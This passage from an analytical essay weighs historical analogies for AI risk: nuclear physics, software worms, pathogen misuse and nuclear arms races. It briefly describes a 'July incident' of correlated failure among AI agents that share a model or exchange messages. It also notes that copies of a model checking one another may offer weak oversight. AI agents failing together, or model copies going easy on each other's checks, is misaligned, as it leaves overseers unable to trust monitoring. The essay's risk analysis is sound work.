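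The cautious side's best reply is that nuclear physicists took the danger seriously before there was anything to see. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and thought of the chain reaction. But Szilard's idea soon led to physical measurements that scientists could use to work out whether a bomb was possible. Nobody has an equivalent theory that connects an AI system's abilities to the number of people it might kill. Rutherford's mistake shows that experts can be wrong to dismiss a danger, but experts have also dismissed many dangers that never appeared, so his mistake doesn't show that experts who dismiss the danger from AI are wrong.

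### Comparisons that still work

Three narrower comparisons survive these objections, because each covers one causal path and not AI as a whole.

The history of software is still a good guide to correlated failure. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows, and warn that a flaw in one popular AI model could affect every product built on it. The July incident fits this pattern, because agents that share a model or exchange messages can fail together. Forecasters should therefore count failures per model or per training run instead of per agent. For the same reason, a company that uses copies of a model to check one another may have less protection than it thinks. But past damage from software is a poor guide to how much harm such a failure could do, because earlier programs could not plan their next step.

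Pathogen research is a useful comparison for deliberate misuse in biology. An attacker with good advice still has to obtain materials, handle them correctly and release them, and weapons programmes have often failed at those steps. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo as a group with limited expertise that could have done far more harm with AI. But Aum had trained scientists and millions of dollars, and its biological attacks still failed. AI would have to supply the practical skill that Aum lacked, and the trial with novices found no clear sign that the models of mid-2025 could do so. More capable models may do better. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would help in either case, and both Hendrycks and colleagues and Narayanan and Kapoor favour it. The comparison does not extend to hacking, because a hacker can use advice to cause harm without handling any physical material.

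Nuclear history remains relevant to rivalry between states. The wartime programmes show how governments hurry when they fear a rival, how badly they misjudge its progress and how secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. These patterns do not depend on the physical nature of the technology. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They worry that officials in a race for superintelligence might accept a risk above 10% if they thought losing would be worse.

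The same history is less useful as a guide to ending a race. Boudreaux and colleagues, in one of the works that Hatz reviews, argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that governments will reach a similar agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. Private companies also lead the development of frontier AI, so an agreement between governments would work only if each government could control its own developers.
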